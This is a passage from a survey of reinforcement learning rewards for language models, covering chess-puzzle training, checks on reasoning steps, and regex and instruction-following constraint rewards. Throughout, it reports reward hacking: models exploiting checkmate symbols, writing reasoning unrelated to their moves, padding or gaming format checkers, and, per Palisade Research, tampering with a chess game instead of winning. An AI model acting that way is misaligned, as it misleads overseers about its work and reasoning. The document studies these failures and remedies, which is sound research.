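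The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward came from a neural network with 270 million parameters, which an earlier project had trained to imitate Stockfish's scores on 15 billion moves. The network predicts the chance of winning after a move, without any search. It solved 95.4% of Lichess puzzles in that project's tests, so its estimates are good but not perfect.

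Training with the sparse reward failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. The dense reward usually did better, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. But every model levelled off at solving 25–30% of the puzzles, while specialised chess models rated around 1,800, the level of a strong club player, solve 66.5%.

Even this result may overstate the model's ability. Chess-R1 writes moves in standard chess notation, which marks a check with "+" and checkmate with "#". A list of legal moves in this notation can therefore reveal the answer to a puzzle that asks for immediate checkmate. Zhang and colleagues switched to plain coordinates such as `e2e4` to remove these clues.

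Hwang and colleagues looked for the cause of the plateau by running two tests on the original models. In the first, a model received a position and up to five moves and had to write down the resulting position. Every model scored 0.0%. In the second, a model had to pick the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions scored between 52% and 54%, barely better than chance.

The team also fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became much more thorough, but their accuracy levelled off at a similar point, and Llama's fell. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the chess knowledge they needed, and that reinforcement learning alone may be unable to supply it.

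The tests make this explanation plausible but do not prove it. When a model writes out a whole position in FEN, one misplaced piece or wrong counter makes the answer wrong. And 1,000 examples is little chess training for a model that starts with almost none.

### Making the policy try other moves

Part of the problem is that the policy keeps trying the same moves. Identical attempts in a group all get the same score, so they provide no training signal, however finely the engine grades moves.

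The method in *VAM*, short for Verbalized Action Masking, forces variety by changing the prompt:

1. The prompt lists all the moves the model may choose from, at first every legal move.
2. The model makes a group of attempts. Any choice outside the list earns a fixed penalty.
3. If no attempt finds the engine's best move, a program deletes the moves already tried from the list.
4. The model tries again with the shorter list, until it finds the best move or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

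Each round counts as a separate GRPO group. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward but without the shrinking list. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of attempts, so the gain did not come from extra sampling.

They also found that models trained on a fixed set of positions solved more puzzles, while those trained on positions from their own games against an engine lost fewer centipawns per move in full games. Puzzles usually contain a decisive tactic, which most positions in real games lack.

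### C1: explanations first, reward second

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) responded to Chess-R1 by teaching the model much more chess before training it with rewards. Their system, C1, starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved almost none of the test puzzles.

For each training puzzle, Stockfish searched to depth 24 and produced its principal variation. A general language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote four to ten sentences explaining how to find the first move. Its prompt included that variation, the tactical theme, the puzzle's difficulty and an instruction to reason as if it did not know the solution. The explanation was meant to work towards the move instead of justifying it afterwards.

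Training C1 to imitate about 39,000 of these explanations raised its accuracy to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning on a separate set of puzzles then raised it to 48.1%. The reward was 1 if the final move matched Stockfish's choice and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the explanations, scored 40.8% on the same test without the engine's help.

The amount of data seems to explain much of the difference from Chess-R1. After imitation, C1 solved only around 20% of the puzzles with about 8,000 explanations and 29.7% with 16,000. The style of the explanations also mattered. Accuracy with 8,000 explanations fell to 16.3% when the teacher no longer had to write as if the answer were unknown. The two projects used different models and tests, so C1's 48.1% and Chess-R1's 25–30% are not directly comparable.

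C1 also shows when a sparse reward is enough. If a policy solves each puzzle 2% of the time, all eight attempts have the same outcome in about 85% of groups of eight. At a 41% solve rate, this happens in fewer than 2% of groups. The true share would be higher because real puzzles vary in difficulty, but most groups at this solve rate contain both successes and failures.

Partial credit made C1's results worse. Its developers tried giving half the reward to a move with the right starting square or the right destination, and accuracy fell to 39.3%, lower than at the start of reinforcement learning. When they gave such moves a fifth of the reward instead, accuracy reached 41.6%. If the solution is a queen move that gives checkmate, this scheme also rewards moving the queen to a square where the opponent can capture it. SQL rewards based on shared words have the same flaw.

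Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but accuracy on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. Each level has only 100 puzzles, so the fall could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's explanations of hard puzzles were less faithful to the real reasons for the move, which left little good reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained KinGPT to name the best move in about 13.4 million positions, without explanations or reinforcement learning. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, far fewer than C1, but it beat C1 on puzzles with the same 20 themes. The margin is uncertain because the puzzles were not identical and Tang also accepted some alternative solutions. Still, a high puzzle score evidently does not require a model to reason in words, so C1's score alone cannot show that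 its explanations help it find the right moves.

### What the reward adds

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models from scratch in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* to separate the effect of the reward from what a model already knows. The models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, learned first from human games on Lichess and then learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on four of the sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from many stages of pretraining. The reward was 1 only if the model played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly.

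The share of puzzles solved on the first try kept rising with this training. The share solved at least once in 16 tries rose for the smallest model, but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly.

These results are compatible because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different puzzles. If a model solves one puzzle 20% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 16 tries is already 97%. Raising the 20% to 60% adds 40 points to the first measure and only 3 to the second. If the model's success rate on another puzzle falls from 5% to zero, the first measure drops by 5 points and the second by 56.

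Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had started below 5%, so the reward did not only reinforce likely moves. But training also raised the probability of some wrong moves.

The researchers measured this last effect on test puzzles, which play no part in training. Although a wrong move never earns the reward, success on the training puzzles probably made the policy more confident in its first choice generally, even where that choice was wrong.

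How well a model did after reinforcement learning depended largely on what it had learned beforehand. The better it predicted human games, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reward training, and models that had seen more games improved faster. This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation of the plateau. It also fits C1, where about 41 of the 48 points came from imitation.

### How general models play

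Large general models have become much better at puzzles. On C1's test, GPT-5 solved 76.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 75.4%, well ahead of C1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25.6%. GPT-5 wrote about 12,200 tokens per puzzle and Gemini about 3,200, compared with C1's 178. On expert-level puzzles, GPT-5 solved 31% and Gemini 44%. These models date from 2025 and have successors, so the current best scores are probably higher.

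Full games are harder, because one mistake can undo thirty good moves. In ChessArena's 2025 tournament, no language model won a game against Maia-1100, a program built to play like a human amateur. About 31% of all games ended because a model repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. Models from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still play full games at roughly the level of a casual player.

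Puzzle scores may also partly reflect memorization, since the Lichess puzzles are public. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* avoids this by using 100 positions that the research group generated itself and that appear nowhere else. Each has a single best move, according to Stockfish.

### What the best move leaves out

Puzzles suit a best-move reward because they are designed to have one clear solution, while ordinary positions often have several good moves. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) used 500,000 positions from human games, and training collapsed when only the engine's first choice earned a reward. The developers then gave a reward of 1 for the first choice, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. This helps when the top moves are close in value, but the steps are fixed, so a second choice that is just as good as the first still earns half the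 reward.

C1's developers accept that their reward would need rethinking for positions with several reasonable continuations. Even some puzzles have more than one solution. If two moves force checkmate in two, a reward based on the stored answer rejects one of them. Ethan Tang therefore uses Stockfish to check whether a different move also brings the mate closer.

An engine's score also assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. Suppose two moves both lead to positions scored 0.00, but any sensible reply draws after the first, while the second requires the opponent to find five difficult moves in a row. Against a person, the second move will win far more often. Converting the score into a human winning chance doesn't help, because the Lichess formula uses only the score, which is the same for both moves.

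A sparring partner for beginners needs to make the mistakes that players at that level make. *Exploring Collaboration* uses positions from players rated 1100 to 2600, each paired with the move the person played, and calls the task behaviour cloning. As the paper describes it, however, the reward depends on the engine's top three moves, so a typical beginner's mistake would earn nothing.

Rewarding the result of a game would remove the need to decide which move is best, but Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models told to win against a chess engine tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

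Chess engines cannot judge explanations. A player who wants to improve needs to know why a move is good, but C1's reward depends only on the final move. A model can earn it with reasoning unrelated to its choice, as in an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) where the move never appears in the reasoning before it. For comments on moves, *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* uses GPT-4o to compare the model's text with a human annotation. This is closer to measuring what a learner wants, but the reward again comes from a learned judge of free text.

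## Right chess moves with wrong reasoning

Rewarding a chess model only for its moves can make its written reasoning less accurate during training, which matters if people use that reasoning to check the model. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in several models. They also tested a remedy called verifiable process supervision (VPS), in which a program checks individual claims in the reasoning as well as the move.

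### Why rewarding the move is not enough

Suppose a model writes that capturing with its rook gives an 87% chance of winning and that a queen move gives 91%, and then chooses the rook capture. If the engine also ranks the capture first, the output receives full reward, even though the model gave the queen move a higher chance of winning. Training then makes the model more likely to produce both the move and the contradictory numbers.

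A move reward can still improve the reasoning indirectly if accurate analysis leads to good moves more often. But if the model can find the move without the analysis, the reward doesn't keep the analysis accurate. For example, when Kim and colleagues used Chess-R1's prompt, some models relied on the "#" that marks checkmate in the prompt's list of legal moves instead of analysing the position.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on the move reward alone, with different output limits. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often worked through long lists of legal moves. With 1,024, it came to use about 200 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy was similar with both limits, so the reward had not determined how the model reasoned.

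*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's reasoning influenced its answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. The test cut the reasoning short at successive points and checked how much the answer changed. After training that rewarded correct answers, the reasoning had less influence than before on 19 of the 40 tasks. Where the trained model's reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to work out the answer from it, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

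### Checking each claim

VPS first makes the reasoning easy for a program to read, and then rewards its content:

1. The model imitates 10,000 analyses that a program assembled from Stockfish's output. Each discusses the engine's three best moves in a fixed template and ends by naming the best one.
2. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own analyses of puzzle positions. Because they follow the template, simple pattern matching can extract the claims.
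3. A program checks each claim against the rules of chess, Stockfish's stored analysis or the model's other claims.
4. The total reward adds up a format score, a move score from the same scoring network as in Chess-R1, and a weighted average of the claim scores.

| Claim | How the program scores it |
|---|---|
| Capture | 1 if the model names the right piece and square, otherwise 0 |
| Check | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
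| Forced mate | Partial credit if the number of moves is nearly right |
| Advantage in pawns | Full credit within 0.1 pawns of Stockfish, falling to 0 at 3 pawns; 0 if the model favours the wrong side |
| Win rate | Full credit within 0.1 percentage points, falling to 0 at 10 points |
| Continuation | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for successive moves that match Stockfish's line, up to the first mismatch |
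| Final choice | 1 if the chosen move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis, otherwise 0 |

In the rook example, suppose Stockfish gives the capture a win rate of 83% and the queen move 60%. The model's claim of 87% for the capture is off by 4 points and scores 1 − (4 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1) = 0.61. Its claim of 91% for the queen move is off by 31 points and scores 0. The final choice also scores 0, because the model chose the move it had rated lower. A missing claim would score 0 as well.

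The seven scores start with equal weights. The training procedure then keeps a running average of each score and moves weight towards the skills with the lowest averages, while keeping every skill above a minimum weight. In the run that Kim and colleagues describe, the weight for recognising checks fell from 14% to the 5% minimum within 20 steps, while the weight for continuations rose to 24% by the end of training.

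The model's training score for continuations stayed below 0.05 despite the extra weight. Under GRPO, a skill provides little signal when every attempt at it scores near zero, however large its weight. Shifting the weights helped more when the model had first imitated a million analyses. Its win-rate claims were then off by an average of 18.7 points, compared with 22.0 under fixed weights.

Stockfish had analysed all the positions in advance, so the checks lengthened a training step only from about 610 to 630 seconds.

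### What happened to the reasoning

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The table shows results on puzzles the models had not seen.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error (points) | Continuation moves matching Stockfish | Choice matches analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, template only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
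| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill, template only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill, move reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Training on the move alone made both models much better at finding the best move but much worse at describing why it was best. After this training, R1-Distill found the best move in 54.1% of positions but passed the consistency check in only 31.2%, so in at least 22.9% of positions it chose the right move without a consistent analysis. VPS kept the gain in accuracy and restored consistency.

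Kim and colleagues take the 31.2% to mean that nearly 70% of R1-Distill's choices contradicted its own analysis. Some of these failures are probably omissions rather than contradictions. The evaluation gives missing reasoning the worst score and counts each missing win rate as an error of 100 points. Writing "50%" for every move would keep the average error at or below 50 points, so an average error of 73.2 suggests that many win rates were missing.

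The smaller Qwen3 models make this clearer. After training on the move reward, the 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions had win-rate errors of 100 and 99.9 points and almost no consistency, which indicates that they had stopped writing usable win rates. With VPS, the errors were 23.8 and 25.0 points, and consistency was about 97%.

### The same effect in arithmetic

The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B. One check tested whether each calculation in the reasoning was correct, and another whether the final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion. They also trained versions with only one check.

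| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Calculation check only | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| Consistency check only | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| VPS, both checks | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Here too, rewarding the answer made it less consistent with the reasoning. At least 13.9% of the model's answers were correct but did not match the conclusion of its reasoning. The calculations became slightly more accurate. They got worse only in a similar experiment with the base version of the model, where the share of correct calculations fell from 66.9% to 61.8%.

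The pattern also appears in tasks without exact step checks. *CLARity* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice legal questions, accuracy rose during training while the reasoning became less consistent with the chosen option. A language model judged the consistency.

### Training on single moves or lines of play

The data a model imitates before reinforcement learning also affects its reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu compared two main kinds of chess data for training Qwen2.5-7B. "Best Move" examples gave a position and the best move, with no reasoning. "Best Line" examples gave the next four to six moves of best play and the resulting change in centipawns. Both models were also trained on some other chess data, then went through the same reinforcement learning, which did not reward reasoning.

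After this training, the Best Move model often chose good moves that were unrelated to the reasoning before them, while the Best Line model's reasoning still mostly matched its moves. The language model gpt-oss-120b rated the reasoning in 400 outputs per model on effectiveness, efficiency and how well it matched the final move. During reinforcement learning, the average of the three ratings fell from 5.7 to 2.2 out of 10 for the Best Move model, but only from 5.7 to 5.3 for the Best Line model.

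The Best Move model chose the best of five moves 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the Best Line model. A third model, trained on Best Move data and then on Best Line data, chose the best move 62% of the time and kept a reasoning score of 5.3, so good play did not require reasoning that was disconnected from the moves.

Training on lines of play preserved the quality of the reasoning only in the larger runs. In smaller runs, which used a quarter of the imitation data and half the reinforcement learning, the average rating of the reasoning fell from 5.0 to 2.4 for a model trained on Best Line data alone, and from 5.6 to 3.5 with other data mixed in.

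The ratings also depend on the judge. On how well the reasoning matched the move, gpt-oss-120b's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of one of the two human raters, who both co-wrote the study. On effectiveness, the correlations with the two raters were only 0.41 and 0.24. The experiments used a single base model, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for others.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model trained on lines of play learns how positions develop and can then describe this in words. A model trained on single moves may learn to recognise a good move without being able to explain it, and then justify a move it has already chosen.

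The Best Move model's reasoning became more factual even as it lost its connection to the move the model chose. Of the moves mentioned in the reasoning, the share that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, possibly because one of the reinforcement learning tasks was to list legal moves. A checker that tested only the legality of the mentioned moves would have recorded an improvement.

On eight tasks where reasoning had lost almost all its influence, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked explanations by o3-mini. Its reasoning then became more influential during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 10,000 analyses, but the models' reasoning still deteriorated under the move reward. The results may differ because the reasoning steps were more useful in Yu and colleagues' tasks. Writing out each stage of a matrix calculation helps a model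 get the answer, but a badly estimated win rate does little to help it find a move.

### Measures that are also rewards

VPS directly rewards accurate win rates, matching continuations and a choice consistent with the analysis, and these are also the main measures of its success. The improvement on new positions shows that the models learned these skills, but not that their reasoning improved in ways the program does not check. REAL's detector scores have the same limitation.

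Some measures improved even though they were not directly rewarded. In the GSM8K experiment, rewarding only consistency produced correct calculations 86.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the answer reward. In chess, Qwen3-8B's analyses covered 44.1% of the engine's top moves with VPS and 30.2% with the move reward, although none of the seven scores rewards coverage.

Three language models also rated VPS analyses higher than free-form reasoning from models that had never learned the template, although move accuracy was nearly equal. For Qwen3-8B, VPS analyses averaged 3.4 out of 5 and free-form reasoning averaged 2.6. The difference was largest for clarity (3.8 against 2.4), but the instructions for judging clarity listed win rates and centipawn evaluations as examples of concrete evidence, and the template includes similar figures by design. The difference was smallest for relevance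 (2.9 against 2.5), which depends more on the position. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the template.

The reasoning still contained many errors. Qwen3-8B's win-rate estimates were off by 21.8 points on average with VPS, and it described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time, although the rules alone determine what a move captures.

### Whether the analysis decides the move

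A model can fill in the template correctly without using it to choose a move. It could pick the rook capture first, then write the highest win rate next to it and pass the consistency check.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's choice of move depends on the win rates it writes by reordering the win rates in a finished analysis and letting the model choose again. The chosen move changed in 93.6% of positions for the VPS model and 41.5% for the model trained on the move reward. The VPS model's final answer therefore depends heavily on the written win rates, as the consistency reward trains it to. But the test doesn't show how the model arrived at those win rates, which could still reflect a preference it had before it wrote anything.

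VPS also hardly improved the moves. Qwen3-8B's move accuracy was 53.6%, against 53.4% with the move reward, even though its analysis was far more accurate. If the models had relied on their analysis to find the best move, their moves would probably have improved more.

An explanation can also name a move without giving reasons that lead to it. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini's explanations to other language models and asked them to identify the move it had chosen. With the board and the full explanation, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 68% of the time. When Parfenova removed direct mentions of moves, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 5% from the board alone, so the explanations had helped it mainly by naming the move. GPT-4.1-mini itself recovered nearly 40% of the moves from the explanations without those mentions, but it may have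 chosen the same moves again from the board.

Stronger play does not guarantee better explanations. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a chess network and trained it on explanations built from its own analysis of later positions. The resulting model, QUEEN, reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2,697, compared with 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet when GPT-5.6 Sol judged how accurately the explanations used chess concepts, QUEEN scored 2.8 out of 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6. GPT-5.6 Sol may have rated its own explanations too generously, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than QUEEN, at 3.3.

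Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on positions with at least five nearly equal moves to check whether it was just explaining the chess network's choices after the fact. QUEEN chose a different move from the network in 53.8% of these positions, so it was not simply copying the network. It could still have chosen its own move before explaining it.

### Step checks outside games

A step check needs claims that a program can extract and a way to tell whether each one is right. ReViSQL's process reward checks only that the required passages are present, not whether the claims in them are right.

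Tasks with written decision rules are good candidates for checking reasoning with a program. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests models on assessing whether a clinical trial is likely to be biased. The procedure uses a decision map to turn answers to a fixed set of questions into a risk rating. A program can check whether the rating follows from the answers. Checking whether the answers describe the trial correctly is harder and would generally require an expert's answers for comparison.

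For fact-checking, *Veri-R1* (2025) scores the evidence a model cites against a reference set. The score is the number of items in both sets divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If the reference set has two items and the model cites both plus six irrelevant ones, it scores 2/8 = 0.25. A reward that measured only the share of reference evidence found would give the model full credit.

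*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* warns that such recall-only rewards encourage padding. In its experiments with access rules, which determine whether to permit a request, the policy exploited step checkers that tended to accept bad reasoning. Checkers that tended to reject good reasoning only weakened the training signal.

When a program cannot check the reasoning steps, a language model can judge them. *PRIME* (2026) added gpt-oss-120b's judgement of the reasoning to the answer check on mathematics and engineering problems, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%. This gain is larger than the one from VPS, but the judge can make errors that the model being trained can exploit. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to reward chess reasoning, the trained model often learned to write as if thinking aloud, and two other language models rated its reasoning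 below the VPS model's.

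## Regular expressions, format rules and JSON validators

VPS could check the claims in a chess analysis because each analysis followed a fixed template, so a program knew where to look for every move and number. The usual tool for such searches is a regular expression, a short code that describes a pattern of characters. For example, `\d+` matches any run of digits. Pattern checks are fast and do three jobs in training:

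- They reward a required form, such as reasoning and answer in separate tags.
- They test whether an output follows instructions about its form or wording, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words.
- They find the final answer in a longer text so that a program can compare it with a stored one.

### Rewarding tags around the answer

Many training recipes tell the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. This regular expression tests for them:

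```
^<reasoning>.*</reasoning>\s*<answer>.*</answer>$
```

The symbols `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the output, `.*` for any text, and `\s*` for optional spaces and line breaks. Even this short rule can reject good outputs and accept bad ones. In Python, the dot does not match a line break by default, so the rule rejects reasoning that runs over several lines unless the programmer turns on an option. `.*` also matches empty text, so two pairs of empty tags pass. An output with two different answers in a row passes too, and the next program has to pick one.

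Designers usually give correct formatting a small share of the reward, such as 0.05 in *Think2SQL* and 0.1 in ChessArena, because a correct answer gets no reward if the program cannot find it. However, a model that has only learned to format its answers can appear to have learned mathematics. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing trained models with one rewarded only for format, to help separate the two effects. They also mention policies that learned to append an answer box because it got them past the checker Math-Verify.

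### Instructions that code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark designed to be a cheap, repeatable test of whether models follow instructions. It covers 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including an exact number of bullet points, a minimum or maximum number of words, required and forbidden words, no commas, and output in JSON, a standard data format. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

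Even simple rules can reject responses that follow the instruction. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text break an exact comparison. IFEval therefore also computes a loose score. The program checks the original response and the seven versions made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. Removing the first line lets correct JSON pass when it follows a line such as "Sure, here is the answer:", an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025).

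The loose score can also count a real failure as a pass. If the limit is 100 words, a 110-word response with 15 words in its first line passes because removing that line leaves 95. GPT-4's loose score was 79.3%, but the strict and loose scores alone don't show how many of the extra passes were deserved.

*Tulu 3* used such tests as a reward, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, a test with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on it.

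### Three empty bullet points

Suppose a user asks for reasons to use a password manager, in exactly three bullet points. A simple checker counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen:

```python
bullets = re.findall(r"^[*-]", text, flags=re.MULTILINE)
reward = 1 if len(bullets) == 3 else 0
```

A stricter pattern, `^[*-] +\S`, also requires a space and then a visible character. The two rules give these results:

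| Output | Simple rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three good reasons, marked with `*` | Pass | Pass |
| Three empty bullets | Pass | Fail |
| Three bullets that each contain only a full stop | Pass | Pass |
| Three good reasons below a heading in bold | Fail (counts four) | Pass |
| Three good reasons, marked with `•` | Fail (counts none) | Fail |

The stricter rule fixes one false pass and one false failure, but a full stop is enough to satisfy it. Requiring at least ten words per bullet would prevent this but still accept thirty words of filler. None of these rules checks whether the response answers the question, so a useless answer can pass all of them.

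In training, a useless answer can earn more reward than a useful one. If the rule checks for three bullets, an answer with three empty bullets earns the reward over one that lists four good reasons. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes a similar case, an instruction to write a one-sentence restaurant review that uses "delicious" at least five times. An answer that only repeats the word passes the keyword rule.

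### Carrying the skill over to new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train models on ordinary requests with added constraints. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The reward was a sum of terms, one for each constraint the output satisfied. The table shows percentage scores for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, does not test the constraints. The last column shows a version that also used a learned reward model.

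| Test | Before training | Constraint reward | Constraint and preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The skill carried over to new constraints, where the score rose by 19 points. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Models did better after training on prompts with up to five or six constraints than on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two.

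This may be partly because models can already satisfy many constraints some of the time. In *VerIF* (2025), two models' success rates on IFEval were more than 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more common.

The carry-over is incomplete even within one type of constraint. Models trained on shifted ranges, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did worse than models whose training covered the tested range. Separately, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checks to build preference pairs for DPO. From the same starting model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval against 79.7% for DPO, but the two were nearly level on IFBench, at 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. Both IFBench scores are far below the 44.6% in the table, so carry-over seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

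Instructions that need a judge are a harder test of training on constraints. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five models on constraints and tested them on three benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria. The trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. One of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, improved from 51.5% to 55.1% on rules about format but fell from 60.1% to 57.0% on rules about meaning.

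### What happens to the text

The fall in AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests that the answers got worse. In one published example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, and words such as "interview" and "shoulder". The trained model's output repeats the required words in bold over and over and never attempts the calculation.

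Strong models can also pass format checks with poor answers. Yoon and colleagues had three language models rate answers to IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, and found that models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a company whose model comparisons many people consult, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone.

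To see how much of this comes from training, Yoon and colleagues first compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also included other tasks, but their own experiments isolate the constraint reward. In those experiments, average constraint satisfaction across the five models rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

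Some loss of quality is acceptable in order to obey the user. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a constraint that each word of a summary must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which the best summary would rarely do. The flower shop's constraints are different because they leave plenty of room for the calculation.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

The preference reward in the table's last column was the first attempt to restore general quality. When an output satisfied a constraint, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to its reward if a reward model scored it above 7 and subtracted 0.5 if the score was lower. General quality almost recovered, but the gain on new constraints shrank from 19 points to under 5. The run may have been shorter than the others, which could account for some of the difference.

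The reward can also reinforce useless answers that satisfy the constraint. With one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that satisfies it earns 2, a useless answer that satisfies it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. If a group of four earns 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the useless answer gets an advantage of −0.15. But if no attempt is both good and compliant, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the penalty has no effect because the useless answer gets an advantage of +1.73.

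*IFDECORATOR* (2025) closes this gap with an all-or-nothing reward. A language model infers what the user wanted and judges whether the response provides it. The response earns 1 only if it passes this and every other check. An evaluation of the Arabic-centred model *Jais 2* (2026) similarly gives zero to incoherent, repetitive or wrong-language responses, however many constraints they satisfy.

Another approach is to include content requirements among the constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trains models to draft a document from an outline, with each rule applying to one section. A section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German, use "tournament" three times, and trace the event back to its first official edition. A program checks the count, and a language model judges the content. Most of the reward depends on content, so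 a document with perfect formatting but no substance scores close to zero. Training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, but training on *LIFT*'s tasks did not.

All these repairs depend on a learned judge, with the usual risk that the policy finds its mistakes. The judge in *LIFT* agreed only moderately with people, with an F1 score of 0.73. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, avoids a separate judge by using the original model's own probabilities:

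1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without.
2. A program calculates how probable the original model finds each answer, per token, as a reply to the request without its constraints. The constrained answer usually gives the lower figure and the free answer the higher one.
3. During training, the program calculates the same figure for each new output. Between the two limits, an output that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1. Below the lower limit, it keeps its ordinary constraint reward. Above the upper limit, it earns nothing.

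A string of bold keywords is a very improbable reply to a question about flower prices, so it gets no bonus. The upper limit exists because rewarding probability alone taught the policy to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict. The bonus is small, but when every attempt in a group satisfies the constraint, it alone determines which attempts GRPO reinforces.

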